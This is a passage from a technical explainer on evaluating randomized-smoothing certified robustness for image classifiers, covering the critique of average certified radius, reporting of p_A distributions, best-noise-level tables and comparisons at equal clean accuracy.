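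The case for average guarantees is much weaker when one false certificate can do serious harm, or when an attacker can choose which image to alter. Average guarantees also assume that future images resemble the calibration images, whereas a per-input certificate is valid for any image.

Even where an average guarantee is good enough, its scores don't belong on the same curve as per-input scores, because the weaker guarantee would look like an improvement. At radius 0.14, running the full certifier whenever the proxy rejects an image certifies 72.35% of images, compared with 70.06% for smoothing alone. The difference of 2.29 points is the proxy's measured error rate, the share of images that the proxy approved and the full certifier would have rejected.

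Subtracting the permitted error from each score makes the comparison less misleading. If at most 5% of images get a false certificate on average, the true certified accuracy is at least the expected score minus 5 points. The proxy's 48.5% at radius 0.14 becomes 43.5%, still slightly above the 41.2% of the deterministic network with two billion parameters. The subtraction is only 0.1 points for per-input smoothing with α = 0.001, but 25 points for *RRISE* at its main setting. It puts the averages on a common scale, but it can't show whether the false certificates are concentrated in one class, such as trucks.

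## When the ranking depends on the summary and the noise level

The certified-accuracy curves of two classifiers often cross, so neither classifier is better at every radius. Many papers therefore also report a single number, the average certified radius, which Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) introduced in *MACER*. It is the mean certified radius over the test images, with wrong predictions and abstentions counted as zero.

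In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop using average certified radius. They surveyed 13 papers on smoothing from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of these customized the network and claimed the best results so far. Seven of the ten based that claim on a higher average radius, although their certified accuracy was not higher at every radius. In one of the seven, by Chen and colleagues, varying the sample size raised the average radius but slightly lowered certified accuracy at small radii.

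### A constant classifier with the higher average

Sun and colleagues illustrate the problem with two classifiers on a dataset with two equally common classes, using σ = 1 and α = 0.001. The first always returns the same label, so it is right on half the images, with p_A = 1. The second returns the correct label on 90% of the noisy copies of every image. The average radii depend on the number of copies:

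| Copies | Constant classifier, radius where correct | Constant classifier, average | p_A = 0.9 on every image, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.131 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 1.500 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 1.826 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice, although neither classifier changes. With more copies the constant classifier stays ahead, and at the usual 100,000 its radius is about 1.9, compared with about 1.3 for the second classifier. The second classifier's radius can never exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, while the constant classifier's radius grows without limit as the number of copies increases.

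Certified accuracy at a fixed radius shows the difference between the same two classifiers much more clearly. At radius 0.5, the constant classifier scores 50% and the other scores 100%, whether 50, 100 or 200 copies are used. At radius 1.0, the scores are 50% and 0%. The second classifier protects every image up to a moderate distance, while the constant one protects half of them out to a larger one.

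These scores also depend on the number of copies. With 100,000 copies, the second classifier's radius is about 1.26, so its score at radius 1.0 rises from 0% to 100%. The figures above assume that exactly 90% of the votes are correct for each image. With 50 copies, an image needs at least 45 correct votes to qualify at radius 0.5. If the votes vary at random, this happens 62% of the time, so the second classifier's score is about 62%, still ahead of the constant classifier's 50%.

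Sun and colleagues prove that a constant classifier can reach any average radius with enough noisy copies. The required number may be far beyond practical use, but raising σ has the same effect without extra copies, because noise can't change a constant output. On CIFAR-10, where each class has a tenth of the test images, a constant classifier with the usual 100,000 copies has an average radius of 0.381σ, or 1.14 at σ = 3. The highest CIFAR-10 average that Sun and colleagues report for a trained network is 0.844, so a classifier that is wrong on 90% of images would rank above it. The average is therefore meaningful only for comparisons at a fixed σ.

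### Why the easiest images count most

As p_A rises, the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) grows at a rate of σ/φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)), where φ is the standard normal density. The rate is 2.5σ at p_A = 0.5, 5.7σ at 0.9, 37σ at 0.99, about 300σ at 0.999, and about 3,600σ at the highest lower bound that 100,000 copies can give. The radius is zero when p_A is below 0.5, so raising an image's p_A from 0.1 to 0.45 adds nothing to the average radius.

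With 100,000 copies, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ. An image that starts at p_A = 0 would have to reach 0.76 to add as much to the average radius.

Large radii may still be hard to obtain. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 requires removing nine tenths of the remaining errors, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown which improvement is harder. The larger radius is also a real gain in robustness for that image, but the average gives this gain the same weight as recognising another image that the classifier used to get wrong.

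### What newer training methods give up

Sun and colleagues compared five newer training methods with ordinary noise training on CIFAR-10. All five had higher average radii at every noise level tested, but lower accuracy at radius 0. With the newer methods, more images had a p_A close to 0 and more had a p_A close to 1.

In *MACER*, for example, Zhai and colleagues add a term to the training loss that rewards larger radii, but only for images the smoothed classifier already labels correctly. Misclassified images contribute only through the ordinary classification loss.

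To measure how much easy images (p_A above 0.5) and hard images influence training, Sun and colleagues compared their average gradients. An image's gradient is the direction and size of the change it would make to the network's weights. Under ordinary noise training, the easy images' gradients were 0.45 times as large as the hard images'. Under CAT-RS, the 2023 method with the highest previous averages, they were 4.28 times as large.

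They then tried to raise the average deliberately, with three changes to ordinary noise training:

1. Partway through training, discard the images whose p_A is below a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5.
2. Show the remaining images more often if their estimated radius is larger.
3. Search for noise vectors of the same length as the random ones that make the network fail, and train on those.

The table shows average radii and certified accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10:

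| σ | Training | Average radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Ordinary noise | 0.486 | 81.3 | 50.0 | – | – |
| | Discarding only | 0.515 | 81.2 | 53.7 | – | – |
| | CAT-RS | 0.562 | 76.3 | 58.8 | – | – |
| | All three changes | 0.564 | 76.6 | 59.3 | – | – |
| 0.50 | Ordinary noise | 0.562 | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| | Discarding only | 0.627 | 68.4 | 49.5 | 29.0 | 13.0 |
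| | CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 |
| | All three changes | 0.760 | 59.3 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |
| 1.00 | Ordinary noise | 0.534 | 51.5 | 36.5 | 23.8 | 13.1 |
| | Discarding only | 0.665 | 46.8 | 37.6 | 28.7 | 20.2 |
| | CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2 | 37.2 | 31.0 | 24.9 |
| | All three changes | 0.844 | 42.0 | 36.5 | 31.1 | 25.6 |

The combined method has the highest average at all three noise levels, but its lead over CAT-RS is clear only at σ = 1.00, where it discarded 42% of the training images. When Sun and colleagues trained three networks per noise level, the averages had means of 0.561, 0.759 and 0.843, so the lead disappears at σ = 0.25. On ImageNet, their method achieved 85% to 97% of the best earlier method's gain over ordinary training.

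The results only partly support the criticism that discarding hard images sacrifices them. At σ = 0.25 and 0.50, discarding alone hardly changed accuracy at radius 0, and it raised certified accuracy at every larger radius reported. Most of the loss at radius 0 came with the search for difficult noise. Discarding alone substantially lowered accuracy at radius 0 only at σ = 1.00, where the drop was 4.7 points.

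The claim that newer methods always lose on hard inputs has an exception. On ImageNet with σ = 1.0, CAT-RS matches ordinary training at radius 0 (43.6% each) and beats it at all seven larger radii compared. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field has made real progress at large radii. Their evidence shows that a higher average can hide a loss at small radii, so readers need the curve to check for one.

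### The case for a single number

The average radius equals the area under the certified-accuracy curve, so it uses every radius, and nobody has to choose one after seeing the results. If one curve is higher than another at every radius, its average radius is higher too.

If an attacker's perturbation is equally likely to have any length from 0 to 4σ, the expected certified accuracy is the average radius divided by 4σ. This upper limit is just above the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify. At σ = 0.50, the expected certified accuracy is 28% for ordinary noise training and 38% for CAT-RS. A user who expects mostly small perturbations should give small radii more weight, and might then prefer ordinary training.

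*Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) reports the average alongside scores at individual radii, to compare classifiers that trade accuracy for robustness. Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023) defend it on similar grounds in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*. More noise enlarges some radii but also causes more wrong labels, which count as zero, so raising σ doesn't automatically raise the average. This holds for ordinary networks but not in general, since the constant classifier's average rises with σ.

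The average is a reasonable supplement to the curve when σ, α and the number of copies are the same for both classifiers. It is weak evidence by itself, because the same average can come from moderate protection for all images or strong protection for half of them.

### Reporting the distribution of p_A

Sun and colleagues propose instead reporting the distribution of p_A over the test images. For every p between 0.5 and 1, a paper would give the share of images for which f returns the correct label on at least a fraction p of the noisy copies. The estimates should use many copies, such as 100,000.

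Readers can then predict the certified accuracy for another radius, α or number of copies without running the network. Sun and colleagues work through an example for their own CIFAR-10 network with σ = 1, at radius 0.5 with only 100 copies and α = 0.01:

1. Radius 0.5 requires a lower bound of Φ(0.5) = 0.691.
2. With 100 copies and α = 0.01, the bound reaches 0.691 if at least 81 copies get the correct label, so the required p_A is about 0.81.
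3. The distribution shows that 31.6% of images have a p_A of at least 0.81, so the predicted score is 31.6%.

With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the same network scores 36.5% at this radius.

Cohen and colleagues report an approximate certified accuracy of 43% at radius 0.5 for their CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.50. With their settings, an image needs a p_A of about 0.845 to count as certified at that radius, so about 43% of the images must have a p_A at least that high. With only 1,000 noisy copies per image, an image with a p_A of 0.845 would get a radius of about 0.43, so the certified accuracy at radius 0.43 should be about 43%.

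These predictions are approximate. An image with p_A = 0.81 gets at least 81 of 100 votes only a little more than half the time, and some images below 0.81 also qualify by luck. A better prediction adds up each image's chance of qualifying:

expected score = (1/m) Σ P(Binomial(n, p_i) ≥ k)

where p_i is the estimated p_A of image i and k is the required number of votes, here 81. Even this is only a forecast of the score and doesn't certify any individual image.

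The distribution also can't predict much beyond the sample that produced it. If the classifier gives all 100,000 noisy copies of an image the same label, p_A could be 0.99995 or exactly 1, and the two values would give very different radii with a hundred million copies. Each distribution applies to only one σ, because changing the noise changes p_A.

Sun and colleagues call one network better than another only if, for every p from 0.5 to 1, at least as many of its images reach p. Under this rule, many pairs have no winner. On CIFAR-10, ordinary noise training is the best method for p between 0.5 and about 0.65 at all three noise levels, so none of the newer methods is strictly better. At σ = 0.50, Sun and colleagues' method has the highest average radius but is the worst of all for p below 0.75.

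For a fixed σ, α and number of copies, the distribution of p_A contains the same information as the certified-accuracy curve, since each p_A corresponds to one radius. Readers can also use the distribution to work out the curve for other values of α and other numbers of copies.

### One table, several classifiers

Even a full set of scores can mislead if they come from different noise levels. Cohen and colleagues trained four CIFAR-10 networks with these certified accuracies in percent:

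| σ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 |
| Best σ for each radius | 83 | 61 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

The last row combines four classifiers, and none of them achieves both the 83% accuracy on clean images and the 14% certified accuracy at radius 1.5. The classifier with 83% certifies nothing at radius 0.5, and the one with 14% labels only 47% of clean images correctly.

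Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best σ for each radius when the number of copies and α are fixed, because a user may choose a radius first and then want the best classifier for it. The combined row suits that purpose well. In their ImageNet summary, Cohen and colleagues also give the chosen σ and the classifier's standard accuracy next to each score, so readers can see that the classifier changes.

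Methods compared in this way need the same set of noise levels to choose from. Without σ = 0.12, the best score at radius 0 in the table above would fall from 83% to 77%, even though the method is unchanged.

Building one classifier that adapts its noise to the image is much harder. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) attempt this in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*. A first smoothed network chooses σ from 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and a second classifies the image with that σ. The certified radius is the smaller of two certified distances: one within which the choice of σ can't change, and one within which the label can't change if σ stays fixed. Each step gets half of α, so the combined guarantee is valid. The method needs no memory of earlier images.

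Using a denoiser and classifier that other researchers had already trained, they report these CIFAR-10 scores in percent:

| Choice of noise | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best σ for each radius | 86.6 | 57.0 | 38.2 | 28.6 | 19.5 | 11.2 | 4.9 |
| σ = 0.5 for every image | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 28.6 | 19.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| σ chosen for each image | 68.3 | 41.3 | 29.0 | 19.9 | 12.7 | 7.6 | 3.5 |

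The adaptive classifier scores far below the first row, so the combined scores are a poor guide to how any one system performs. It also scores below constant noise of σ = 0.5 at every radius in the table up to 1.5, and scores higher only at radii where σ = 0.5 can no longer certify anything. Compared with constant noise of σ = 1.0, it scores slightly lower at radius 2.0 and 20 points higher at radius 0. Fine-tuning the classifier raised its score at radius 0.5 to 45.3%, still below the 49.5% for constant noise without fine-tuning.

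### Comparing at equal clean accuracy

Fixing σ doesn't always make a comparison fair, because the same σ can have very different effects under different methods. Nandi and colleagues show this with two kinds of noise, Gaussian and uniform, against an ℓ1 attacker. The ℓ1 size of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute changes to all colour values. For this threat model, earlier theory favours uniform noise, but a comparison at σ = 0.25 suggests the opposite:

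| Noise | σ | Clean accuracy | Average ℓ1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.25 | 76.4% | 0.430 |
| Uniform | 0.25 | 86.4% | 0.331 |
| Uniform | 1.00 | 75.2% | 0.967 |

With uniform noise between −λ and λ, the ℓ1 radius is 2λ(p_A − 0.5), so it can't exceed λ, which equals √3σ. At σ = 0.25 the limit is 0.433, so no image can be certified at radius 0.5, while about 40% of images reach that radius with Gaussian noise. But clean accuracy at this σ is 10 points higher with uniform noise, and a user could give up that difference for larger radii. Raising σ to 1.00 for uniform noise lowers its clean accuracy to about the Gaussian level and makes its average radius more than twice the Gaussian one.

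Nandi and colleagues therefore propose choosing a level of clean accuracy, tuning each method to reach it, and then comparing robustness. The tuning should treat training noise and certification noise separately, because their best values can differ. For a network trained with Gaussian noise of σ = 1.00, certifying with σ = 0.80 instead of 1.00 raised clean accuracy from 45.9% to 47.0% and the average ℓ2 radius from 0.492 to 0.531.

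This kind of comparison also helps test the criticism of newer training methods. Consistency training penalizes a network for giving different predictions on noisy copies of the same image. Nandi and colleagues compared it with ordinary noise training at seven levels of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. At about 60% clean accuracy, the average ℓ2 radius was 0.734 with consistency training and 0.527 without it. At about 74%, the averages were 0.545 and 0.455. The higher average with consistency training therefore doesn't come only from accepting more wrong labels. The two networks may still fail on different images, and an average can't show whether one of them does poorly on a particular class.

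A user can consider clean accuracy and certified accuracy at the radius of interest together, without using an average. At radius 0.5, the best-σ row from Cohen and colleagues lists σ = 0.50, which gives 43% certified and 66% clean accuracy, while σ = 0.25 gives 42% and 77%. A user who requires at least 75% clean accuracy would choose σ = 0.25, losing one percentage point of certified accuracy and gaining eleven of clean accuracy.
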